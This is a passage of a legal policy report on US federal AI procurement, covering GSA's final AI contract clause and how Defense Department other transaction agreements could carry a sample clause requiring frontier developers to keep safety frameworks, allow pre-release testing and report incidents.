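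Other companies worried more about who would be responsible. Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform company liable for every aspect of how someone else's model behaves. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement similarly argued that contractors using models they don't control could not, for example, guarantee that a model was neutral or force its developer to reveal the intermediate steps behind an answer. The Coalition says in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that its members account for a significant percentage of sales under GSA contracts, so GSA had practical reasons to listen.

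Nvidia argued that a company that publishes an open model has no way to accept a flowdown, because it may never see government data or know that a contractor is using its model. Nvidia warned that the draft would therefore exclude such models from government contracts. Its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

This principle makes sense for a data clause, but it would undermine the sample clause, because safety frameworks and pre-release tests concern the company that trained the model, whether or not that company handles a customer's data.

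Not every critic wanted GSA to withdraw the clause. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower license and the new risk-based approach to foreign ownership. It still wanted a clearer scope, a phased start and workable rules for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other civil society groups objected to the draft's "unbiased AI principles", which came from an executive order on what the administration calls "woke AI". In the March text, these principles had required AI to be truthful and not to favor "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

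### The final clause

GSA announced the final version on September 28 as a class deviation, and it took effect on October 19, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. The table compares the three versions.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts where an LLM processes government data | Purchases where an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
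| Precedence | Over any conflicting vendor terms | Less clear, since GSA clarified this point in the final text | Over any conflicting vendor terms |
| Flowdown | Contractor responsible for outside AI providers | To subcontractors in four defined roles | To subcontractors that do specified AI work and handle government data |
| Incident notice | Security incidents within 72 hours, then daily updates | Incidents within 72 hours | Material violations of the clause within 72 hours |
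| Foreign components | Banned | Allowed if the contractor manages the risk of foreign control | Foreign-control requirements remain, with exceptions to the flowdown |
| Open models | No special treatment | Open-source components allowed with security safeguards | Fully open models and open-source components exempt from the foreign-control flowdown; open-weight models are not |
| Embedded features | No exception | Embedded products and incidental features exempt | Exempt if the agency does not require or access the LLM feature or use it on government data |

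GSA largely accepted Nvidia's principle. It removed the definitions of the four roles and tied the flowdown to handling government data. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from Wiley, the clause flows down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data in the product the agency is buying. The clause defines "subcontractor" to cover suppliers that process, transmit or handle that data.

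Under this wording, OpenAI would probably be a subcontractor when a reseller sells ChatGPT access to an agency, because the agency's prompts go to OpenAI's servers. But if an integrator runs a copy of a model on its own equipment, the developer might never handle government data and so might not be covered. A sample clause with the same flowdown could therefore miss developers whose models run on air-gapped networks.

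The main contractor must still implement the clause, but GSA asks it to use "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors rather than guarantee their behavior. The contractor can show compliance through flowdown clauses, written attestations from subcontractors and records of its own checks. This partly addresses Palantir's complaint about being responsible for other companies' models, although Palantir would still have to collect those assurances.

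GSA exempted fully open models from the foreign-control flowdown, but not open-weight models. A fully open model has public architecture, weights, code and data, while an open-weight model has public weights but not public training code and data. A popular model that anyone can download could therefore still be hard to use in a government product if its developer keeps the training data private.

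GSA dropped most of the "unbiased AI principles." Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their LLMs prioritize accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Vendors can promise this much more easily than political neutrality. Contractors may still have to explain how they test for compliance with the principles if the government asks.

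Some of GSA's changes went against vendors. The final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. It also lets the government suspend use of an LLM at any time, whereas the June draft had allowed suspension until the contractor fixed performance problems. But the clause now caps what a contractor owes for the cost of shutting the system down at 25% of the order's value if the government terminates the order for cause.

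The clause keeps the March draft's override of vendor terms, but the override probably matters less without the broad licence. It applies only to terms that conflict with the clause. A developer's ban on mass surveillance does not obviously conflict with a rule about protecting government data, so the ban might remain in force. The clause would, however, override terms that let the developer train on customers' prompts.

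Reactions to the final text were mostly relieved. Jessica Tillipman said "Hallelujah" about the removal of the neutrality wording (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). GSA also added a definition of "government usage context" that closely resembles a test she proposed at the July session. The definition protects records that reveal how the government works, even if no single record does so alone. A developer could learn a lot about an agency's plans from when and how its staff use a model, without reading anything secret.

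The Center for Democracy & Technology called the final terms a significant improvement but thought officials might still use the accuracy requirement to pressure a vendor politically. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried about what "unsolicited ideological content" means. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, said several provisions could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

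### What legal basis GSA gave

GSA issued the clause by updating a standing memorandum on its overhaul of the GSAR. The July edition, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), bases all of its deviations on the executive order and the OMB memorandum directing agencies to simplify their acquisition rules. It allows a deviation to add text to match the overhauled FAR or to include language that an executive order or OMB memorandum requires.

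Parts of the AI clause fit this description. The order on ideological neutrality supports the terms on accuracy, and OMB's memo on buying AI calls for some of the data protections. Other parts, such as the 72-hour notice of violations and the detailed rules on open models, look more like GSA's own policy, and GSA would have to defend them as essential to sound procurement.

None of this fully answers Palantir's objection. The deviation text lets contracting officers use a GSAR clause without separate permission, but the clause must still satisfy the 1994 act's limit on uncommercial terms. GSA made the clause easier to defend by moving it closer to commercial practice, but didn't establish that it could have imposed the March version.

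A challenger could also object that GSA is leaving formal rulemaking until later, although 41 U.S.C. 1707 normally requires public comment first. GSA could answer that it already took comments on the June draft for 47 days. The challenger could reply that the final text differs from that draft in its definitions, flowdown and suspension rights. GSA has not given dates for the formal rulemaking, which will include another comment period.

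### How close the clause comes to a safety condition

The March draft contained no requirement to publish or follow a safety framework, and the final clause does not appear to contain one either. The March draft let the government ask for documentation, including system cards (reports in which developers describe a model's abilities, limits and test results). But it asked mainly for documents vendors already had and did not require vendors to act on their contents, so a developer with a weak safety framework, or none, could have complied.

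GSA came somewhat closer to part (b) of the sample clause. The final clause lets the government run automated assessments of an LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". An agency could arguably use this right to test whether a model helps users make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. But in the March draft, the right covered the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so the agency would normally test a version it was already using. The agency could stop using a model that failed, but the developer could keep selling it to everyone else.

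The March draft also asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. The aim was apparently to keep a sudden change of model from disrupting an agency's work. The provision did not guarantee early access, since the new version could already have been public for months.

Federal officials review some new models for security risks under a White House framework that is separate from purchasing rules. In August, officials said these reviews would cover closed models but not open ones for now, as Will reports in the article on industry's comments.

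The clause's most direct safety term requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, increases bias or makes the model perform worse. The March draft included a similar duty, so it survived both rounds of comments. It is a useful precedent because it requires a vendor to report a change that could make its model more dangerous. But the clause doesn't require the vendor to keep its guardrails or tell the public that it has weakened them.

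The incident rules are of limited use for part (c), despite their deadlines. In March, GSA took its definition of an incident from federal information-security law, which mainly concerns the security of information and computer systems. If a private customer had used a model to plan an attack without affecting any government system, the contractor might have had nothing to report. The final clause requires 72-hour notice of material violations of the clause itself, but a model could be dangerous without violating the clause, as long as it handled government data correctly.

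The adoption of clause 552.239-7001 is therefore good evidence that an agency can add terms about its own data and the service it receives. It is much weaker evidence that it could add one about how a developer tests models for the whole market. Vendors objected strongly even to duties related to government use, and GSA responded by tying those duties more closely to government data. Parts (a) and (b) of the sample clause would require GSA to impose duties less closely tied to government data.

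### Which purchases the clause reaches

The clause applies to GSA's own contract vehicles. Alston & Bird lists the Schedule, the Governmentwide Acquisition Contracts for information technology, and OASIS+, a set of contracts for professional services. The clause could cover an AI subscription that a Defense Department office orders from the Schedule, but it would not cover the department's OTs with developers or a cloud contract that another agency made under the FAR.

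Even on GSA's own contracts, coverage depends on when each contract receives the clause. New contracts must include it if GSA issued the solicitation on or after October 19. For existing contracts, the July memo lets contracting officers decide whether to make GSAR changes, with "appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor may be entitled to something in return. Will reports that contracting officers have the same discretion over the AI clause.

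GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule through Refresh 34 on November 6, 2026, after a webinar for contractors on October 26. It is unclear whether the refresh happened then. Until a Schedule contract includes the clause, an agency ordering a model under it might not get the new protections unless the contracting officer adds them to the order. OpenAI's latest OneGov deal started on October 1, before the clause became mandatory, but GSA could have included the clause early or could add it later.

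Some companies have warned that they might seek government business outside GSA because of the new terms. If a safety condition applied only to GSA's contracts, a developer could avoid it and still sell to federal agencies through cloud providers and integrators.

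## When may the Defense Department use an other transaction agreement?

Congress allows the Defense Department to use other transaction agreements (OTs) for research, for prototypes and for production that follows a successful prototype. A purchase that fits none of these normally needs a FAR contract. Neither the FAR nor GSA's AI clause applies to OTs.

### From NASA to the current statutes

The term "other transaction" comes from the 1958 law that created NASA and let it enter into contracts, leases, cooperative agreements and "other transactions." In 1989, Congress gave the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency temporary authority to use other transactions for research, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). Congress later made the authority permanent and extended it to the whole department. A 1993 law extended the authority to prototypes, and Congress replaced that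 law in 2015 with what is now 10 U.S.C. 4022.

Section 4021 covers OTs for basic, applied and advanced research. Where practicable, the government should pay no more than the other parties. A joint study of how to stop models from leaking classified information could qualify, but a purchase of working software would not. Section 4022 covers prototypes and the production that follows them, without section 4021's limit on the government's share of the costs. Section 4023 covers purchases for experiments and tests.

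Some civilian agencies have broader authority. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (Kwastel and Murphy, 2026) lists several that can use OTs for more than research and prototypes: NASA, the Commerce Department, the Federal Aviation Administration, the National Science Foundation, the Office of the National Cyber Director and Homeland Security's nuclear detection office.

### What counts as a prototype

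The legal meaning of "prototype" is wider than the ordinary one. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, a prototype project can be a proof of concept, a business process, agile development work, a demonstration that something is useful in operations, or "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". Congress added this definition in December 2022. Technology already on sale can therefore qualify if the department is trying it out or using it in a new way.

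The project must also be directly relevant to making the department's personnel more effective in their mission, or to improving its equipment and systems. Before the 2022 change, only military personnel counted, so an AI tool for civilian office staff would have been harder to justify.

A $200 million agreement with a frontier developer to build AI agents for cyber defense and office work would probably pass this test, because connecting a commercial model to the department's own data and procedures is a new application of that model. OpenAI's 2025 award is close to this example. An official told DefenseScoop that the company would "prototype agentic workflows", and OpenAI mentioned health care for service members and analysis of acquisition data as possible uses.

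If the $200 million paid only for chatbot subscriptions, the case would be weaker. The department could call the first few months a pilot, but it would have trouble explaining why a pilot needed millions of users or lasted for years. Kwastel and Murphy, of the research organization MITRE, say that the current statutes don't accommodate purely commercial purchases with nothing left to develop. They want Congress to add a section 4022a allowing OTs for such purchases. The department could then buy ordinary subscriptions outside the FAR without calling them prototypes, and a safety clause that applied only to FAR contracts would not cover them.

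The department's own regulation could also expose its agreements to legal challenge. The 1993 law covered only prototypes relevant to weapons, and 32 CFR Part 3 still has that limit. In *Telesto Group v. United States* (2025), a protest over an Army business system, the Court of Federal Claims noted this in a footnote but did not rule on it because Telesto had not raised it. Kwastel and Murphy think the court was signaling that it would hear a challenge based on the regulation, and they want the department to rescind it. A rival that challenged the $200 million agreement on this ground would have a better argument against the office work than against the cyber defense.

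A challenger might have trouble finding somewhere to bring its case. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that GAO generally considers only whether an agency should have used a procurement contract instead of an OT. The Court of Federal Claims hears OT protests connected with a procurement, which can include protests over a prototype meant to lead to production.

### The four ways to qualify

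Even a genuine prototype must meet at least one of four conditions:

1. At least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution participates "to a significant extent".
2. All the significant participants, other than the government, are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
3. Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the project's total cost.
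4. The agency's senior procurement executive determines in writing that exceptional circumstances justify an OT.

A frontier developer will often meet the first condition on its own. Under the U.S. Code's *Nontraditional defense contractor* definition, a company qualifies if, for at least a year before the department seeks offers, it has had no defense contract or subcontract subject to full coverage under the federal cost accounting standards. The company's size doesn't matter. GAO classes Microsoft as nontraditional, although the department obligated $1.7 billion to it through OTs in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. OTs are exempt from the cost accounting standards, and commercial contracts usually are too, so a developer could sell to the department for years without losing its nontraditional status.

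The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 makes the status easier to keep by doubling the threshold for full coverage to $100 million, according to Mondaq's *FY26 NDAA*. The Senate also wanted to let companies qualify based partly on how they allocate research costs. Congress dropped that provision from the final act, according to Washington Technology's *Expanded ‘non-traditional’ contractor definition dropped from final NDAA* (2025).

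Mergers can complicate the test because it applies to an "entity". If xAI's owner, SpaceX, had a contract subject to full coverage, xAI's eligibility could depend on which company signed the agreement and whether the department treated the two as separate.

A developer that didn't qualify could bring in a nontraditional company to do a significant part of the work, or it could share the cost. If the department spent $200 million under the cost-sharing condition, the developer or other non-federal sources would have to contribute at least $100 million. The developer could not count money it had already spent training its model, because only spending after the agreement takes effect counts, apart from some costs incurred during negotiations.

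### Who has to approve the agreement

The approval rules depend on what the department expects to spend, including all options.

| Agreement | Expected cost | Approval under section 4022 | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Up to $100 million | No special approval | None |
| Prototype | Over $100 million, up to $500 million | Head of the contracting activity | None |
| Prototype | Over $500 million | Senior procurement executive | At least 30 days before |
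| Follow-on production | Up to $100 million | No special approval | None |
| Follow-on production | Over $100 million | A senior official named in the statute | At the time of use |

For prototypes, the directors of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Missile Defense Agency make these decisions for their own agencies.

The $200 million agreement needs approval from the head of the contracting activity, even if the department obligates only 1% of the money at the start, as it did with OpenAI. This official must determine in writing that the agreement meets one of the four conditions and that using an OT is "essential to promoting the success of the prototype project". The official can't delegate the decision. The statute doesn't require the official to consider whether the developer has a safety framework or has tested its models.

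Congress has made large OTs easier to approve. In 2017, it doubled the two approval thresholds for prototype agreements, from $50 million and $250 million to $100 million and $500 million. Until December 2024, an agreement between $100 million and $500 million needed the senior procurement executive's approval, and a larger one needed an under secretary's. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the 2026 act only corrected the spelling of "Under Secretary" in section 4022 and did not change the approval rules.

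The thresholds also apply to each transaction separately. None of the department's four 2025 agreements with frontier developers required advance notice to Congress, although their combined ceiling was well above $500 million.

### From prototype to production

The department must use competitive procedures for prototypes "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives it more freedom than the usual contract rules. It doesn't have to issue a formal request for proposals, and can choose companies based on short white papers or oral presentations.

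If the department chose a company competitively for a prototype project and the company completed it successfully, the department can give that company the production work without another competition. The department doesn't have to mention this possibility in the original request for proposals. It can use another OT or a FAR contract for the production work, and the award doesn't have to meet any of the four conditions again.

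Section 4022 sets no maximum value for production agreements, so a $200 million prototype could lead to one worth billions. In the largest example GAO describes, Microsoft modified its commercial augmented-reality headset for soldiers and received a ten-year production OT worth up to $21.9 billion. The program had technical problems and the Army scaled it back, obligating about $1.4 billion by April 2025.

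In 2018, GAO applied the requirement to complete the prototype when it sustained Oracle's protest against a production OT that the Army had awarded to REAN Cloud. The OT was for cloud services and was originally worth up to $950 million. GAO found that REAN had not finished the prototype and that the prototype agreement had not provided for follow-on production. Congress has since relaxed the rules on announcing and structuring production awards, but the prototype must still be complete.

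The statute lets the department decide when a prototype is successful. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department's OT guide recommends setting clear criteria before choosing a prototype for production, though this isn't mandatory. The department could use those criteria to get part (b) of the sample clause, for example by counting the prototype as successful only if the developer had given government testers access to its next model before release. The developer would have a strong reason to agree, since most of the money is in production.

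A production OT above $100 million needs a written determination that using the authority is "essential to meet critical national security objectives". For an agreement made by the department's AI office, one of two under secretaries would probably make that determination.

If the department used a FAR contract for production instead, it would have to include any safety term again under the FAR's rules. The department planned to move 10 of the 18 weapon systems in GAO's sample from prototype OTs to standard contracts, partly because standard contracts give it more information about costs. For a frontier model, the new contract would probably be commercial, so the limit on uncommercial terms could apply to a safety term that the developer had already accepted in the prototype agreement.

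### Buying models for experiments

Section 4023 lets the department buy things for experiments or tests "by contract or otherwise". It used to cover listed categories such as ordnance, telecommunications and medical supplies, and AI software did not fit easily into any of them. The 2026 act replaced the list with "demonstrations, prototypes, products, supplies, parts, accessories, auxiliary services, and design for products or services", according to the U.S. Code's *Procurement for experimental purposes*. The new wording is broad enough to cover a frontier model.

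This authority has none of section 4022's four conditions or approval thresholds. Its main limit is on quantity. Ordinary defense procurement law applies once the department buys more than it needs for purposes such as prototyping, technical evaluation and safety. The department may also buy enough to keep some working capability after the experiment. It isn't obvious how to measure quantity for a hosted model, which a customer could use for ten tests or ten million conversations under the same agreement. The department could count users, tokens or months of access, and the choice could affect whether a purchase exceeds the limit.

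Under section 4023, the department could pay a developer for early access to an unreleased model and have its own staff test it for dangerous capabilities. This would achieve much of what part (b) of the sample clause is for, without a FAR clause. But the developer could refuse to sell, and the department would have to buy access again for each new model unless the agreement covered future ones.

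The 2026 act also created a separate OT authority for military construction and repair, according to Holland & Knight (2026). That authority doesn't cover purchases of AI models.

### The March 2025 software directive

The Defense Department now uses OTs by default for many software projects. In a March 6, 2025 memo, *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality*, the Secretary of Defense made the Software Acquisition Pathway, a process for delivering software in frequent updates, the department's preferred way to develop software. The memo also made commercial solutions openings and OTs the default ways to solicit proposals and make awards for projects on this pathway.

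The directive did not change the law. It applies only to projects that meet the requirements of the commercial solutions or prototype statutes and are still in the planning phase. Because it concerns software development programs, it may not cover an office that just wants chatbot subscriptions.

But the memo could make it harder for the military services and defense agencies to adopt the sample clause as a general policy. It bars them from issuing further guidance that restricts this default unless a statute requires it. An official could still negotiate the clause for a single agreement, but a service that required the clause in every software OT might violate the memo.

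In April 2025, President Trump also directed the department to prefer commercial solutions and OTs in its purchases generally. In a November 2025 memo, Hegseth said the under secretary for acquisition would soon require OTs and other alternatives to FAR contracts "whenever feasible", according to JD Supra's *The Rise of OTA in Defense Contracting, Part 5*.

The first directive had little visible effect at first. The department recorded 2,069 OT awards and modifications in the third quarter of fiscal 2025, compared with 1,979 a year earlier. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found that OT spending rose in the Air Force and Navy from the second quarter to the third but fell in the Army, while spending through commercial solutions openings fell across the department. GovWin said the directive appeared "stillborn", though software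 programs take time to plan and these figures cover only the first few months. Its later report, *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026), described OT spending as steady.

### How much the department spends

Defense obligations for prototype and production OTs had already risen from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, before the directive, according to GAO. Prototype obligations fluctuated during that period. They were about $15.6 billion in fiscal 2021, when the Army alone obligated $3.4 billion through OTs for the COVID-19 response, then fell to $10.7 billion the next year and recovered to $16.1 billion by 2024.

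The department obligated $62.9 billion through OTs from 2021 to 2024, 90% of it for prototypes. Production OTs grew from $1.2 billion to about $2 billion a year. GAO gives no separate total for AI, but the sums visible at award for the four frontier developers would be a tiny part of these figures.

### Do OTs deliver what supporters promise?

Supporters say that OTs are faster and bring in companies that avoid ordinary defense contracts. When the 2025 directive was released, a defense official told reporters it would help nontraditional commercial firms "play in the game" alongside the big defense contractors, according to Stone of Reuters. GAO's evidence gives some support to both claims. Space Force officials said that an OT with oral presentations cut two to three months from an expected five-month selection process. An official at the Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites,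 said its OTs looked more like commercial contracts and attracted companies that would not otherwise have worked with it.

The argument about access is weaker for frontier AI because the four main developers already sell through GSA, so they don't seem to need an OT to do business with the government. An OT may still suit them better for custom or classified work, where the two sides have to work out what to build.

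Critics complain that the department can't show whether OTs work. For fiscal 2023, it told Congress that prototype OTs had led to 48 standard production contracts, but GAO found that only seven of the 48 were such contracts and most were OTs. The department also reports that about 94% of OT money went to agreements with significant participation by nontraditional companies, but it doesn't know how much those companies got. A nontraditional company might have done most of the work under an agreement or supplied a single important part.

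Competition is harder to judge. Ten vendors received 57% of the money from 2021 to 2024, but four of them manage consortia (groups of companies that compete for projects) and pass most of it on to their members. Four of the others were traditional defense contractors. The Congressional Research Service notes a complaint that officials award OTs to such companies partly to avoid the work and oversight of ordinary contracts. A company that wins a small competition for a prototype can then get a much larger production award without competing again.

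Some purchases also don't look much like prototypes. The Army used a production OT to buy a commercial rifle sight and had obligated $49.4 million by April 2025. The Space Development Agency planned to have more than 100 satellites in orbit by 2026 through prototype agreements alone. Its satellites last about five years, and it replaces each generation under new prototype OTs, so it never has to move to production.

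The department could do the same with frontier models. Developers release new versions every few months, and each could be the subject of another pilot or novel application. The department could keep extending or replacing prototype agreements, without having to declare the prototype complete, while millions of people used the models every day. Each agreement of up to $500 million could go ahead without a decision by an under secretary or advance notice to Congress.

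## Which legal duties remain in an other transaction agreement?

A frontier developer that signs an other transaction agreement (OT) with the Defense Department avoids most procurement law. It must still obey laws that apply to everyone, such as export controls, and a few duties that Congress wrote into the OT statute. Some other laws apply only if their wording is broad enough to cover OTs. None of these laws requires or forbids the sample clause, so the agreements officer, who signs an OT for the government, can ask for all of it or leave it out.

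The Department of Defense's main advice on these agreements is its *Other Transactions Guide* (2023). The guide is not a regulation, and parts of it are out of date, including its account of who approves large agreements. But MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*, a reference page for acquisition staff, still relies on it, and the department does not appear to have replaced it.

### Rules that fall away

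An OT is by definition not a procurement contract, so laws that cover only procurement contracts do not apply to it. The Department of Defense took this view in a September 2024 proposal to update its OT regulation, *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects*. The FAR, the DFARS and several statutes therefore do not apply to OTs.

| Subject | Rule for procurement contracts | In a prototype OT |
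|---|---|---|
| Competition | Competition in Contracting Act | Section 4022's looser duty to compete where practicable |
| Costs | Cost accounting standards and certified cost data | The parties agree what cost information the developer provides, if any |
| Disputes | Contract Disputes Act | No statutory process, though the agreement can create one |
| Inventions | Standard patent rights under the Bayh-Dole Act | The parties negotiate patent and software rights |
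| Added terms | Limit on uncommercial terms in commercial contracts | No equivalent limit |

The last row matters most for the sample clause. A developer selling under FAR Part 12 can object that private customers do not get early access for testers. A developer negotiating an OT can also refuse the term, but it has no rule to cite in support. An OT is therefore the easiest agreement in which to include the clause without action by Congress or the president.

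The clause is also easiest to omit from an other transaction (OT) agreement. The procurement lawyer Zach Prince told Federal News Network that some acquisition staff wrongly believe parts of the FAR must be read into OTs. If an agreements officer left out the sample clause, the government probably could not ask a court to read it into the agreement under the *Christian* decision, even if the FAR made the clause mandatory in ordinary contracts.

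### Laws that still apply

Criminal and fraud laws mostly don't depend on the type of agreement. The False Claims Act covers false requests for federal money whether or not they come under a procurement contract, so it would apply to a developer that accepted the sample clause in an OT and lied about compliance to get paid. Bribery laws, false-statement laws and export controls also apply. Export controls may require a developer to get a license before sharing certain technical data with foreign staff.

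Appropriations law still limits what the department can promise, and the guide warns that using an OT does not change what a particular fund may pay for.

If a project involves classified information, the developer must follow the industrial security rules in 32 CFR Part 117. For sensitive unclassified information, the guide tells officials to ensure compliance with NIST SP 800-171, a security standard for contractors' own computer systems. The handling rules also apply to every subcontractor that receives the information. They protect the government's information, so they would not normally require a developer to secure the weights of its commercial model. But the department might treat a model retrained on classified data as classified, and the rules would then protect its weights too.

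32 CFR Part 236 contains the existing duty closest to part (c) of the sample clause. It requires defense contractors to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours, and it expressly covers OTs. A developer would have to report an intrusion into a system holding covered defense information, but not a private customer's use of its model to plan an attack.

Section 4022 adds two duties. Its agreements count as federal procurements under the Procurement Integrity Act, which restricts job talks between officials and bidders and the disclosure of bid information. The U.S. Code also requires agreements that provide for more than $5 million in payments to let the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, examine the records of the parties and other participants. Some companies that have not recently given the government audit access are exempt from the records requirement.

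It is unclear how the $5 million threshold applies to the AI prototypes, because OpenAI's agreement has a $200 million ceiling but its HigherGov record lists a potential value of under $2 million. An official who counted the full ceiling would have to include the records clause, while one who counted only the recorded value might not. Even if included, the clause would give GAO a right to examine records but not to test models. GAO might be able to read a developer's safety evaluations if they were relevant to the agreement, but it could not demand access to the next model under this clause.

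### When the wording decides

Many laws don't mention OTs, so lawyers have to work out whether Congress meant to include them. Morrison Foerster (2020) starts with a statute's text, then looks at its place in the U.S. Code and its legislative history. The Anti-Kickback Act refers to a "contract or contractual action" to obtain goods or services, which the firm thinks is broad enough to cover the department's prototype OTs. The drug-free workplace rules are in the same part of title 41 but apply only to procurement contracts.

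The table applies this approach to the bans that Congress extended to commercial products and to some other laws.

| Law | Key wording | Does it cover prototype OTs? |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky ban | Agencies may not "use" the products | Yes |
| Section 889, Part A | Agencies may not "procure or obtain" banned equipment | Yes |
| Section 889, Part B | Agencies may not "enter into a contract" with a company that uses it | Yes, according to the department |
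| TikTok ban | Covers "information technology", including some contractor equipment | Yes, according to the department |
| Section 5949 chip ban | Agencies may not "procure or obtain" banned chips | Probably, from December 2027 |
| Anti-Kickback Act | "Contract or contractual action" | Probably |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | "Financial assistance" | Disputed |

The Kaspersky ban is the simplest case, because it prohibits agencies from using the banned software however they got it. Part A of Section 889 is nearly as clear, because it covers obtaining equipment or services as well as procuring them. The department may not be "procuring" when it signs an OT, but it is certainly obtaining any equipment or service it gets under the agreement.

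It is less clear whether Part B, which concerns equipment that a company uses itself, applies to other transaction agreements, because a developer could argue that "contract" in a procurement law means a procurement contract. The Department of Defense rejected that reading in its *Implementation Guidance for Section 889(a)(1)(B) Prohibition*, a memo issued on August 13, 2020, the day Part B took effect. It told agreements officers to put FAR clause 52.204-25 into every new prototype OT and to have bidders make the related declaration. Officers also had to add the clause whenever they extended an older agreement or moved it to a new phase.

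(The clause numbers may confuse readers of newer agreements. The July 2026 deviation text issued by Tenaglia (2026) puts the department's own rules on this equipment in DFARS Part 240.)

The memo is a useful precedent because the department made a FAR clause standard in agreements that the FAR does not cover, without writing a new regulation. A senior official could do the same with the sample clause. The 2020 memo implemented a statute, while a safety memo might rest only on policy, but section 4022 doesn't seem to require more than that. The March 2025 software directive could prevent an individual military service from issuing such a memo, but the Secretary of Defense could change the directive.

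When Congress doesn't specify whether a law covers other transaction agreements (OTs), agencies may treat them differently. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination in programs that receive federal financial assistance. Inside Government Contracts reported in 2018 that several agencies had applied it to funding under OTs, while the Defense Department described its prototype OTs as "acquisition instruments" and not assistance.

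A safety law written for "procurement contracts" would not cover OTs. "Procure or obtain" would be much better, and "any agreement under which an agency obtains access to a frontier model" would be clearer still. Congress would also have to choose the right way to implement the law. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act, on AI security, covers companies with OTs, but a DFARS clause alone would not bind them, so the department would also need something like the 2020 memo.

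### What the parties can negotiate

The guide tells officials to assume they may use a practice that serves the government's interest unless a law, regulation or executive order forbids it. It also warns agreements officers not to simply copy earlier agreements or templates. The assumption makes it easier to try the sample clause once, but the warning makes it harder to make the clause standard. If OpenAI accepted the clause in June, the officer negotiating with Google in July could start without it.

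The guide covers most of the terms the FAR would otherwise supply. None of its advice in the table was written for the sample clause.

| Subject | The guide's advice | How an officer could use it for the sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Follow the rules for classified and controlled information | Extend the protections to the model's weights |
| Data and software | Decide early what the government needs and what rights it should have | Require test results and incident reports as deliverables |
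| Testing | Define success before choosing a prototype for production | Make access for government testers a condition of success |
| Changes | Say whether the government can change terms on its own, and whether it must pay for doing so | Reserve a right to update the definition of "frontier model" |
| Termination | Set the grounds, notice period and amounts due | Let the government end the agreement if the developer abandons its framework |
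| Subcontracts | Decide which terms flow down | Bind the developer when a cloud company signs the OT |

According to the guide, officials should include known terms in the solicitation but can add others during negotiations or ask companies to propose their own. A developer could therefore offer to follow its safety framework before anyone asked. After the parties sign, the government usually needs the developer's consent to add the clause, unless the government reserved the right to make changes itself. Extensions are a good time to ask because the developer wants something too. The department extended OpenAI's agreement by a year in 2026 and could have asked for the sample clause then.

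The agreement would also need a remedy. In FAR contracts, standard clauses set how the government can terminate and what it owes if it does. Under an OT, an officer has to write those terms or accept some uncertainty. The guide mentions arrangements in which the government pays only when the company reaches a milestone, or can recover its investment if the agreement ends early. Withholding a milestone payment until testers get access would probably work better than suing a developer months after it released the model.

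Disputes over what the clause means could be a bigger problem. A developer might say that an incident was not "serious", or that it had followed its framework because the framework allowed exceptions. The guide recommends procedures for settling disagreements before going to court, with deadlines for raising and answering them. If the clause requires reporting within 72 hours, the parties would also want to agree that the developer must report first and dispute the definition later.

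None of this gives the department a reason to ask for the clause. In its dispute with Anthropic, it used its bargaining power to remove the company's limits on military use. An officer under pressure to get new models quickly might see a safety framework as one more thing to negotiate.

### What the released AI agreements contain

Parts of the 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are public because Biddle obtained them through a lawsuit. The government redacted many pages. Some duties in the visible text resemble the sample clause, but none matches it.

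All four companies agreed to brief the department on how their models perform and where the technology is going. They also agreed to give feedback on its AI strategy and take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss how they would respond to an imagined event. In return, the department could give them test datasets and briefings on its missions and plans.

The agreements also scheduled "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", with the stated purpose of helping the department understand risks from "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features". This is the closest the visible text comes to part (b), since it concerns models the department does not have yet. But the developer does the forecasting, and government testers do not get to examine an unreleased model and reach their own conclusions.

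Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Biddle that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence. Khlaaf wants independent assessments instead. The criticism also applies to parts (a) and (c) of the sample clause, because the developer would write its own framework and decide, at least at first, which incidents were serious. Part (b) would give the government some way to check.

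OpenAI's February 27, 2026 amendment for classified networks has a section called "System Oversight" that the government redacted in full. The section could require incident reports or government testing, or cover something unrelated, such as who manages user accounts. The documents Biddle received on Google and xAI contain no section with that name, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

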